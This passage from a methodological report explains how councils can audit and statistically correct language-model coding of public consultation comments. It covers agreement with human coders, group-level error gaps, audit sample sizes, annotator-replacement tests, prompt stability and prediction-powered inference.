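A model can also read too much into short answers, and the answers in Cox's Bazar averaged only 14 words. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), one of the people who compared GPT-5's coding with their own complained that it over-interpreted short, unclear responses, though they would still have been comfortable using it for the rest of the analysis.

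Over-counting may also persist. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), GPT 5.2 looked for three fairly concrete topics in 23 interviews about research data and found them in 10, 21 and 15 interviews. The original human coders had 30 interviews and found the topics in 9, 22 and 15. GPT 5.2 therefore found all three topics in a larger share of its interviews. The seven interviews it didn't have might contain few of these topics, so the evidence is only suggestive.

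A council can check whether its tool makes more coding errors for some groups only if it knows which group each speaker belongs to. Guessing from names can make a gap in error rates look smaller or larger than it is, because each guessed group mixes people from several real ones (*Who Gets Counted?*, 2026). An optional question about age, occupation or ethnicity on the consultation form would give the council better data, although people who skip it may differ from those who answer.

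## Is human coding a sound standard for judging a model?

Most of the tests so far treated human codes as correct and counted every difference as the model's mistake. But some codes are debatable, like "safety" for the Station Street cleaner's comment, and a model's code is not obviously wrong if it matches one careful reader's code but not another's. Comparing a model with human coders also cannot reveal a bias that the coders share.

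### Do models now match people?

The best evidence that they do comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which repeated the coding behind 14 political science papers. The researchers, three doctoral students, took 100 random texts and one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each paper. They and 13 models then used the same codebook to decide whether the concept applied to each text. The table splits the concepts by how well the students agreed with each other.

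| | Seven concepts with higher agreement | Seven concepts with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Students with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with students, 12 of 13 models (alpha) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models matching one student when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models matching one student when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

Only the oldest model, Mistral 7B, clearly fell short. On the harder concepts, the other 12 models agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with each other. That can happen when a model applies a vague rule more consistently than people do.

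Models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the students. The researchers measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that applied the concept. This measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. For the seven concepts with higher agreement, disagreement among models averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so a mismatch with a human coder is not necessarily the model's error.

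Experts also had trouble with the texts that the models disagreed on. Five experts coded 20 texts each from two of the papers. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time where the models agreed least. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks. The crowd workers' codes matched the students' codes less well than the models' codes did.

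This is a strong case for treating current models as competent coders, but the human benchmark was low. The students had no training or practice round and did not discuss difficult cases, and the researchers accept that a trained team would probably agree more. The researchers avoided discussion so that people and models would have the same information, which makes the comparison fair. But a council deciding whether to replace a trained team needs to know how the model compares with that team.

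The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the exercise with three detailed codebooks from other projects. With one codebook, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the six original coders at about 0.44, and the coders agreed with each other at 0.45.

Models do worse on some material. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, had seven models code 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. On the larger of two sets of features, the best model's average F1 was only 0.41 against an expert's codes. Scores were also low on some unambiguous features. Two people agreed almost perfectly on whether a ritual involved singing in unison (kappa 0.92), but the best model had an F1 of 0.75.

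Goodall and colleagues say that one model matched human reliability on synchronised dancing, because its F1 and the human kappa were both 0.79. But F1 is never lower than kappa for the same pair of coders, so two people with a kappa of 0.79 would have a higher F1, and the model fell a little short of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two were very small, so newer ones may do better. Scores were also lower for texts from Oceania than for other regions, so a model that matches people on familiar material can do worse on less familiar cultures.

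### When a comment has no single right code

Improving the codebook removes some disagreement. One of the 14 concepts was whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and the students' alpha on it was only 0.27. After they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha rose to 0.64. It probably helped that the students had written the new rules and were coding the same texts again. But most of the recent models also improved, as did crowd workers who had no part in writing the rules. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

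For comments that remain ambiguous, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range. Let Yᵢ be 1 if comment i opposes the plan and 0 if it does not, and let Aᵢ be 1 if the comment is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. With N comments, the share of opponents lies between

(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ  and  (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

The lower figure counts every ambiguous comment as not opposing, and the upper figure counts every one as opposing. Suppose two groups of residents send 100 comments each:

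| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly oppose | 35 | 25 |
| Clearly do not oppose | 55 | 45 |
| Ambiguous | 10 | 30 |
| Range for the share who oppose | 35% to 45% | 25% to 55% |

Opposition could be 20 points higher in group A or 20 points higher in group B. The range of possible opposition in each group is as wide as that group's share of ambiguous comments, and the range for the gap between the groups is as wide as the two shares combined.

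Staff can estimate the share of ambiguous comments without reading them all. They judge ambiguity in a random subset, use disagreement between models as a guess for the rest, and adjust the guess by how far it was off in the subset. For example, if models disagree on 15% of all comments, but the share staff judge ambiguous in the subset is 5 percentage points higher than the share models disagree on there, the estimate becomes 20%.

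The ranges can be too wide to be useful. When the researchers read 200 passages from United Nations speeches to see whether the passages framed climate change as a security issue, they classed 24 (12%) as ambiguous. At that rate, a comparison of two groups would have a range of 24 percentage points. The basic method also assumes that the codes for clear comments are right, so it doesn't account for comments that coders were sure about but got wrong.

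### Judging codes without knowing who assigned them

Scoring a model by its agreement with human coders also penalises it for finding something they missed. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by having an independent expert compare codes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The texts were 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Five models and three people who had trained together coded the messages using 72 codes, and each message could have several. The researchers measured agreement as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that two coders both assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder gives the cleaner's comment "access" and "safety" and another gives it "access" and "public transport", they share one of three codes and the score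 is 0.33.

Agreement averaged about 0.52 among the human coders and 0.30 between them and the models, so by the usual standard the models did much worse. But the expert also compared a person's codes with a model's for the same message. Where the expert had a preference, it was for the person's codes in 265 cases (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

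The even split depends on which models were included:

| Model | How often the expert preferred it to a human coder |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

Only the last two results differ significantly from 50%. The results might have favoured the models if a study had tested only the top two, and would have favoured people if it had tested only the bottom two.

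The gap between 0.52 and 0.30 may also partly reflect habits that the human coders developed in three rounds of joint practice. The models received the coders' written definitions but not their discussions. Shared habits raise agreement within the team whether or not they improve the coding.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the human coders shared a bias on some codes, applying them too cautiously. Their main example is the code for teaching English language skills. The coders agreed on it fairly well, but where only the models or only the human coders had used it, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human coders'. The 30% doesn't fit the explanation very well, because cautious coders should miss cases but usually be right about those they code. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so the choice could have depended on the other codes in a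 set. For some other codes, such as the one for adapting support to students' levels, the expert strongly favoured the human coders (86% to 27%).

A preference for answers with more codes might explain some of the results. Human coders assigned 1.52 codes per message on average, while the three models that did best assigned 1.64 to 2.10. GPT-4o, which did badly, left 41% of messages without any code. Comparing only answers with the same number of codes would test this.

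The study used only one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the human coders. The study is good evidence that low agreement with human coders doesn't prove a model is worse, but much weaker evidence about whether the model or the human coders are right on any particular code.

### Four models read the same comments

Anyone choosing between a person and a model also has to consider which model to use, because two models can agree on who supports a rule but describe the arguments very differently. *When Models Disagree* tested this on its 1,260 comments about the US food-assistance rule, which would require shops that accept the benefits to stock a wider range of food. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium labelled each comment's stance and main argument, using five versions of the same prompt.

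Every model's average stance accuracy was between 93% and 96%, judged against 150 comments the researchers had labelled. But GPT-5.4 produced 237 different themes on average and Mistral only 137. Themes that one model produced under two prompts had a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for themes from different models. The choice of model therefore affected the themes more than the wording of the prompt did.

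The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 themes that nutrition experts had developed for the same comments. The table shows how often the four models chose the same theme.

| | Models' own themes | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement about stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

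The researchers argue that the list suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. They have a point, since the models still chose different themes for 61% of comments, and their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%. A shorter list also leaves less room to disagree, so the fall from 78% to 12% does not show that the models came to understand the comments in the same way.

Some of the original disagreement was probably superficial, though. One convenience store worker objected that fixed stock levels would leave perishable food to spoil. The models labelled the comment "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". "Small store burden" and "small business impact" are almost the same idea, but "inventory waste" is a different argument, which an agency might answer differently.

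The prompts also allowed only one main argument per comment. If one model labels the cleaner's comment "access" and another labels it "safety", they count as disagreeing even though both labels fit. Allowing several codes per comment would show how much of the disagreement is real. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from mistakes by weaker models, since Mistral had the lowest accuracy on the experts' list.

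The human labels also changed in a follow-up, in which one person labelled 40 of the comments, saw the models' labels, and then revised 21 of their own. Twelve of the new labels matched an idea a model had suggested, and nine introduced a new idea. In one case, a model's evidence made the person realise their label had been too narrow. The revisions may have improved the labels, but they also mean a human standard depends on what the coder has seen before choosing a label.

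#### When models agree and are still wrong

Both *When Models Disagree* and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it misses errors that all the models share.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found such errors in transcripts of maths tutoring. Two researchers coded why a student had gone wrong in 100 cases and settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the final human codes at only 0.52 to 0.60. Neither the models' majority vote (0.57) nor a newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning (0.59) raised agreement with the human codes above this range.

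The models leaned towards diagnosing a misunderstood concept. They did so for 61% of the cases that people had coded as slips in carrying out a correct method, although there were only six such cases. People classified 21% of all the cases as having too little information for a diagnosis, while each model classified only 9 or 10% that way. In one case the student's answer broke off halfway through a division, and all three models still diagnosed a misunderstood concept.

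More capable models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that agreement predicts correctness only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59, and is least useful for the most consistent frontier models. Even on the political texts that divided the three students, the models' average disagreement was 0.250, about what an 11-to-2 split would give, so most models gave the same answer on many of those texts. A council should therefore also read some of the comments on which all its models agree.

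### Equal agreement can hide unequal errors

Cohn and colleagues' models agreed with the human codes about as well as the two researchers had agreed with each other before discussing their differences (0.59). The models would therefore pass the test that the political science models passed, even though their errors clearly leaned in one direction.

Errors like these can also create a false gap between groups. In the example above, group A had 10 ambiguous comments and group B had 30. Suppose two human coders and a model all code the clear comments correctly. For each ambiguous comment, the human coders in effect guess at random, while the model always chooses "does not oppose".

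| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between the two human coders | 95% | 85% |
| Average agreement between the model and a human coder | 95% | 85% |
| Average human count of "oppose" | 40 | 40 |
| Model's count of "oppose" | 35 | 25 |

In both groups, the model agrees with the human coders exactly as often as they agree with each other. But its codes show a 10-point gap between the groups where the human coders' show none on average, because the human coders' guesses cancel out and the model's do not. Group B might write shorter or more ironic comments. The political science replication did not compare groups of speakers, so it can't rule out this kind of error.

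Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found a real example in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. GPT-4o mini's average precision and recall across emotions were nearly the same for all the tweets (0.55 and 0.70) as for those in the dialect (0.57 and 0.69), but the model wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the dialect tweets as in the others and missed joy four times as often. SpanEmo, an older and widely used program, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others.

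Only African American coders who spoke the dialect decided the labels for the dialect tweets, while all the coders helped to label the rest, which complicates the comparison between the two sets. This difference probably does not explain the result for anger, because the African American coders reported more anger than the others, which should have made the models' detections look more accurate. It could explain part of a similar result for disgust, which the other coders saw in the dialect tweets more often than the African American coders did. The models are old or small, and recognising emotion is not the same as coding opinions, but a consultation tool that measures sentiment could easily make the same mistake.

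### Biases that people and models share

Human coders can make the same error as the model they are checking. In the Austrian experiment on party names, both people and models rated a statement on immigration less positively when it carried the Freedom Party's name. An auditor comparing their codes for those statements would have counted the shared reaction as agreement.

A given team's biases are hard to predict. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Webb Williams and colleagues, which found that partisanship and gender can influence coders. But gender biases among American coders did not appear among Dutch ones, so finding no bias in one team is weak evidence that another team is unbiased.

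A counterfactual test can check people as well as models. A person who sees the same statement twice may remember it, so the Austrian researchers gave each of their ten coders every statement once, with a randomly chosen party name or none. A council could randomly assign names and jobs to comments in the same way. If staff code comments as "access" less often when they believe a cleaner wrote them, their codes are a poor standard for testing whether a model treats cleaners fairly.

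Hiding everything about the speaker can remove information that helps coders. The party name distracted coders from the words, but in the tweet-labelling research that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes, knowing the probable dialect helped people understand the words. Coders who already know the dialect can understand them without being told who the speaker is.

### Who should code a community's speech?

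Dorn and colleagues compared three African American coders who spoke the dialect with nine coders who did not. The first group agreed more about anger (average kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the second), but the models usually agreed more with the second group. The models and the second group also reacted more strongly than the first group to profanity, which in the dialect can be an intensifier or a joke. An auditor who used only the second group as the standard would therefore overrate the models. The first group is a small sample, but the comparison shows how much the choice of coders can matter. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* reports a null result for coders' demographic groups, so the choice does not always matter.

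Members of a community don't necessarily agree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women to code posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. In interviews, coders connected their judgements with their own histories.

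These coders had no training and often couldn't tell who had written a post or for whom, so better instructions and more context might have raised agreement. The researchers also recruited them through networks for people in AI and don't claim that they represent whole communities. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on one person to represent a community. When community coders still disagree after discussion, a council should keep their separate codes and treat the comment as ambiguous, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

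Coders from a community can also improve the codebook. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), Kenyan coders labelled which group a passage targeted. They disagreed about two ethnic groups that make up about 17% and 13% of the population and hold much of the political power. One coder had labelled a group in power as an ethnic minority, which fits its share of the population but not its political position. After discussion, the team added a new label, "large ethnic groups". More coding by outsiders or a model using the original list would not have fixed the problem, because the list lacked the right category. Community coders should therefore join while the codebook is still a draft.

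## How is a model's coding audited against human coding?

An audit compares a model's codes with the codes people assign to a sample of the same comments. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes most of the procedure below. A council that wants to compare groups of speakers will need to add to it.

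1. Two people write the codebook and separately code 30 to 50 comments with it, then rewrite the rules they disagreed about. Running several models on the same comments can also show which rules are unclear, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends. These pilot comments play no further part in the audit.
2. The council decides how much error it can accept before it sees any results. If it expects to report a 10-point gap between tenants and homeowners, a false gap of 5 points would be serious.
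3. Staff fix the model version, its settings and the prompt, and keep a record of all three.
4. They draw a random sample from each group. Small groups need a higher sampling rate, because the audit will calculate error separately for each one.
5. Two people code every sampled comment without seeing the model's codes or each other's.
6. They calculate their agreement, and only then discuss their disputes and settle on final codes. They mark a comment as ambiguous if they still disagree.
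7. The model codes the sample. For each code and each group, staff count the codes it wrongly added and the ones it missed. Additions minus misses, divided by the number of comments, is the group's net error. If net error differs between groups, the model is creating or hiding a gap. (The regression test used in Cox's Bazar does this for several characteristics at once.)
8. The council decides code by code what to leave to the model. Liu and colleagues concluded that models could handle six of their 72 codes with little or no review, while fifteen clearly needed people.

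### Tuning the prompt on other comments

Revising a prompt can bring a model's coding much closer to human coding. Fang and colleagues had a model rate how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2. On the first ten conversations, it matched the expert ratings three times and was one point too high seven times, for a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. One of its explanations showed that it was also counting whether a goal was measurable and easy to act on, criteria that were not in the rubric. After the researchers revised the prompt, alpha reached 0.89.

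A prompt's score on the comments used to develop it overstates how well the prompt will do on new ones. Suppose a council tries ten prompts on the same 100 comments, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 90% on average, purely by luck.

Fang and colleagues therefore divide the hand-coded texts into three parts: 10 to 20% for writing prompts, 40 to 60% for choosing between finished prompts, and 20 to 30% for one final test. Anyone who changes the prompt after the final test needs new texts to test it again.

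These proportions work better for checking overall accuracy than for testing for bias. If a council has 500 hand-coded comments and uses 30% for the final test, it has only 75 comments in each of two groups. The council should set the size of the final test first, then develop the prompt on whatever other comments it can code by hand.

### Coders who see the model's answer

An audit might try to save time by showing coders the model's codes and asking them to correct mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the human codes. The study mainly used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid vaccination and local support. Five crowd workers coded each excerpt, and the majority decided which of 20 codes applied. Only some of the workers saw GPT-4's suggestions.

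The majority assigned 40% of the codes that GPT-4 had chosen when there were no suggestions and 81 to 87% when there were, whether or not the screen said that the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its codes had not changed.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed the findings about the community. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest personal motivation. Workers who saw GPT-4's codes found 19, making data tied for the second most common.

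Some suggestions may have corrected real oversights, since crowd workers miss things, but the experiment had no expert codes to check them against. Trained coders might also be harder to sway. Even so, a score based on assisted codes is a poor measure of the model, because the model's suggestions influenced the codes it is scored against. Consult's score may also be inflated, because its reviewers started from the tool's own codes. In the experiment, assisted workers took longer per excerpt, though they also had an extra question to answer.

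Fang and colleagues suggest that a strong model, ideally not the one under test, could draft the standard for people to verify, but these results are evidence against that shortcut. In the New York data, GPT-4's codes matched those of Llama 3.1 70B better (F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unassisted workers' (0.47 and 0.44). A draft by one model would therefore probably pull coders towards the other model's answers too.

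### How many comments does an audit need?

The number of comments needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) ÷ d²

In this formula, d is the difference the council wants to detect, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances in the two groups. For an error rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For error rates of 10% and 15%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.05², or about 680.

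| Difference between the groups | Comments per group |
|---|---|
| Error rates of 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| Error rates of 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| The same, with a strict correction for testing 20 codes | about 1,300 |
| Recall of 80% and 70%, for a code that applies to 20% of comments | about 1,450 |
| False gap of 5 points, with 10% of codes wrong in each group | about 620 |
| False gap of 20 points, with 10% of codes wrong in each group | about 35 |

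An audit with 200 comments per group can reliably detect a difference in error rates only if one group's rate is about double the other's. If the rates are 10% and 15%, the audit has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference, so a few hundred comments in total can easily miss a bias that matters. Comparing recall requires even more comments because only those that deserve the code count towards it.

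The last row is the Station Street example. Comparing net errors would reveal that false gap with a few dozen comments, while no sample size would be large enough to reveal it by comparing error rates. An audit limited to a small sample should therefore at least check the direction of the errors.

A council should also report the margin of error for the difference in error rates between groups. With 200 comments per group and 10% of codes wrong in both, that margin is about 6 percentage points either way. Even if the audit found no significant difference, the true gap could still be big enough to matter.

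At PNNL's estimate of five minutes per comment, each coder would need about 113 hours to code 1,360 comments. That may be reasonable for a national consultation with 100,000 responses, but a council with 300 responses should probably have people read them all.

A large consultation may include a group of only 100 people. Staff can code that whole group by hand, but they should not compare those codes with the model's codes for everyone else. If the model generally over-counts a theme, the small group would seem to mention it less than others do, even if it doesn't.

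### Can the model replace one of the coders?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way for an organisation with several coders to test whether a model could do the job of one of them. The test needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one coder. For each comment, calculate what share of the remaining coders agree with the model, and what share agree with the coder who was left out.
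2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the coder's, and give the coder a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all comments to get ρ(model) and ρ(coder).
4. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(coder) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

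Suppose the model and two of three coders apply "safety" to the cleaner's comment. When the audit leaves out the third coder, the model agrees with both remaining coders and the third coder agrees with neither, so only the model gets a point. When the audit leaves out one of the other two, the model and that coder each agree with one of the remaining coders, so both get a point.

The recommended ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained coders and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace, and the test is most lenient when those people are experts. A council should decide for itself how much accuracy it would give up to lower the cost.

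Calderon and colleagues tested six models from around 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But the results depended on the task. For pictures of skin lesions, every model passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape.

The basic test can pass a model that misses every use of a rare code. Suppose a code applies to 5 of 100 comments, and three coders agree on all 100. A model that never assigns the code ties with every coder on the other 95 comments, so ρ(model) is 0.95 and ρ(coder) is 1. The gap of 0.05 is small enough for the model to pass, even with an ε of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a version that gives rare codes more weight. A consultation should use that version, since most of its codes will be rare.

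#### A newer version of the test

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people code every text. It repeatedly draws three human codes per text, replaces one with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. The model passes if the increase in disagreement (1 − alpha) is reliably no more than 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance, a model that never assigns a rare code should fail. About 100 texts are often enough for the test.

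The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, in 201 combinations. With one standard style of prompt, 35% of the combinations passed. The abstract's figure of "about half" comes from letting each model use whichever prompting technique worked best on the same texts, the kind of selection Fang and colleagues warn against. The 35% figure is a better guide for a council that fixes its prompt in advance.

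Some evidence suggests that the test passes the right models. On one image dataset with known correct answers, it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues also applied the test to a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the coders, but only Gemma 3 12B passed for every demographic group of coders tested separately. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for Latinx coders. Some of these failures may reflect uncertainty, because agreement among the human coders was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test.

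These were groups of coders, but a council mostly needs to compare groups of speakers, such as tenants and homeowners. Running either test separately on each group's comments would help, but both tests measure agreement, not the direction of the errors, so a model that passes still needs the comparison of net errors.

### Would another run, prompt or model give the same result?

A model can code the same comment differently on another run or with slightly different instructions. In business research, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that minor choices, such as prompt wording or the choice of model, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

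They suggest measuring this variation in the same way as intercoder agreement. A council can run the same prompt on its audit sample five times, then five rewordings of it, then the original prompt on several models, and calculate kappa or alpha for each set of results. The Prompt Stability Score, which Barrie and colleagues introduced and *PromptResponse* (2026) describes, covers the first two steps. It generates rewordings of a prompt automatically and measures consistency within and across them.

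Agreement between annotations made with different prompts or models varies a lot between tasks. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning produced annotations that disagreed by more than the roughly 20% that researchers usually consider a problem among human coders. By contrast, *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) used four combinations of prompt and model to predict ratings from survey texts, and the predictions differed by at most one point in 93.5% of 9,961 cases.

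A one-point difference between ratings can matter. GPT-4.1 mini gave exactly the same rating as GPT-4.1 in only 47% of cases. If most of the differences go in the same direction, the average rating moves by about half a point.

*The signal is the ceiling* also reports that predictions are more stable when the text is clear. A group that writes short or ironic comments may therefore get less stable codes, so a council should measure stability separately for each group.

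However, a model that always reads "lovely plan" as support is stable but always wrong about the cleaner. The council learns more by recalculating its finding with each prompt. If the gap between tenants and homeowners stays between 8 and 11 points across ten prompts, the wording hardly matters. If the gap ranges from −2 to 14, the council has no finding to report. The council should choose the ten prompts in advance and publish all the results. Otherwise, as Camuffo and colleagues warn, someone could keep changing the prompt until it gives the answer they want.

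Providers can change a cloud model without notice or withdraw an old version, as Fang and colleagues point out. A council can check for changes by keeping its audit sample and running it through the model again at intervals. If more codes change than usual between runs, the council should compare the model's codes with the human codes again. This takes little extra work, since people have already coded the comments. But if staff use those comments to adjust the prompt for a new version, they will need a fresh sample to test the prompt.

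### Having a model check its own codes

An audit may reveal that a model assigns some codes far too often. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a second pass. GPT-4o first coded 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects had succeeded in their trial period. For each of six codes, a researcher then read 60 emails that the model had given that code.

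For two codes, only 8% and 12% of the assignments were wrong, and the researchers left them alone. For the other four, 20 to 53% were wrong. The errors were of two types:

- **Misinterpretation** breaks the codebook's definition. The code "mentor engagement" required a comment on the quality of the mentoring, but the model also assigned it to emails that merely mentioned a mentor.
- **Meta-discussion** is text that discusses a criterion without applying it. An email might debate whether a policy was really a requirement, without stating whether the project complied. On Station Street, "Everyone keeps bringing up access, but that isn't what this consultation is about" could wrongly get the code "access" in the same way.

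In the second pass, GPT-4o received the email, the code's definition, its own earlier explanation and a description of the two error types. Its instructions were to remove a code only if none of the original reasons for it held up. It checked only the codes it had already assigned, about 15% of all its decisions, which kept the cost down.

| Code | Wrong assignments, of 60 checked | F1 before second pass | F1 after | Kappa before | Kappa after |
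|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Technical and market | 47% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

These gains are useful, especially for the two worst codes, but they are probably overstated. Those two codes each applied to only 4 to 5% of the 150 random emails in the final test, or about six to eight emails. To get steadier estimates, Dunivin and colleagues added results from the emails they had checked earlier, but they had also used those emails to work out what the second prompt should look for. The person who checked those emails had also read the model's explanations, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced the judgements.

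Part of the gain may also come from a change in the rules. The researchers recognised meta-discussion as a problem only after the first pass, then scored both passes against a stricter rule that excluded it. Adding that rule to the first prompt might have achieved some of the same improvement without a second pass.

The study also shows why an audit needs a random sample. The first pass had an F1 of 0.83 for mentor engagement on an earlier test set of 120 emails, and 0.55 in the final test. The researchers had deliberately included more emails with the codes in the earlier set, which gave the model fewer chances to assign a code wrongly. The stricter rule may also explain some of the drop.

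A second pass that checks only assigned codes cannot recover codes the model missed, so it would do little for a tool like Consult, which left themes out more often than it added wrong ones. In the Station Street example, a perfect second pass would remove the ten false opponents in group A but leave out the ten missed opponents in group B. The model would then count 40 opponents in group A and 30 in group B, so half of the false gap would remain. Dunivin and colleagues suggest also checking a sample of the texts that did not get a code and, if many should have received it, running a second pass on those texts too.

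This work did not compare groups of speakers, so it is unknown whether a second pass reduces or increases group-dependent error. A council that uses a second pass should audit the final codes, after both passes.

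## Can a human-coded sample correct a model's errors?

The human codes from an audit also show whether a model's totals are too high or too low, and by how much, so an analyst can adjust them. **Statistical correction** uses a random human-coded sample to remove a model's average error from an estimate.

### The basic correction

If people coded every comment in a consultation, their average for a yes-or-no code would equal the model's average plus the average difference between the human codes and the model's. The model's average is easy to calculate because the model has coded everything. The average difference is unknown, but a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of it:

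corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ modelᵢ + (1/n) Σ (humanⱼ − modelⱼ)

The first sum covers all N comments, and the second covers the n comments in the sample.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 comments as supportive. In a separate human-coded random sample of 400 comments from the same consultation, it misses 36 supportive comments (9% of the sample) and wrongly labels 12 others as supportive (3%). The model underestimates support in the sample by 9 − 3 = 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30 + 6 = 36%.

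Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the margin of error as

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the model's codes ÷ N)

For a yes-or-no code, the variance of the differences is the total error rate minus the square of the net error, as the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) show. Here that is 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.1164, and the variance of the model's codes is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21. The margin of error is about 3.5 points either way.

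The council could also use only the 400 human codes. If support is also 36% in those codes, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 400), or about 4.7 points. To reduce it to 3.5 points without the model, people would have to code about 740 comments. If each comment takes five minutes to code, using the model saves every coder about 28 hours.

This formula, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, is older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to many other kinds of estimate.

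### When correction makes an estimate less precise

The correction removes the model's average error however bad the model is, but a bad model can make the margin wider than human codes alone would. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it by giving the model's codes a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

weighted estimate = w × model's average + average of (human − w × model) in the sample

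Setting w = 1 gives the basic correction, and setting w = 0 uses only the human codes. The analyst picks the weight that gives the smallest margin of error. The table shows these margins in percentage points, calculated for 10,000 comments and 400 human codes.

| True share | Model misses / wrongly adds | Human codes alone | Basic correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% support | 9% / 3% | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
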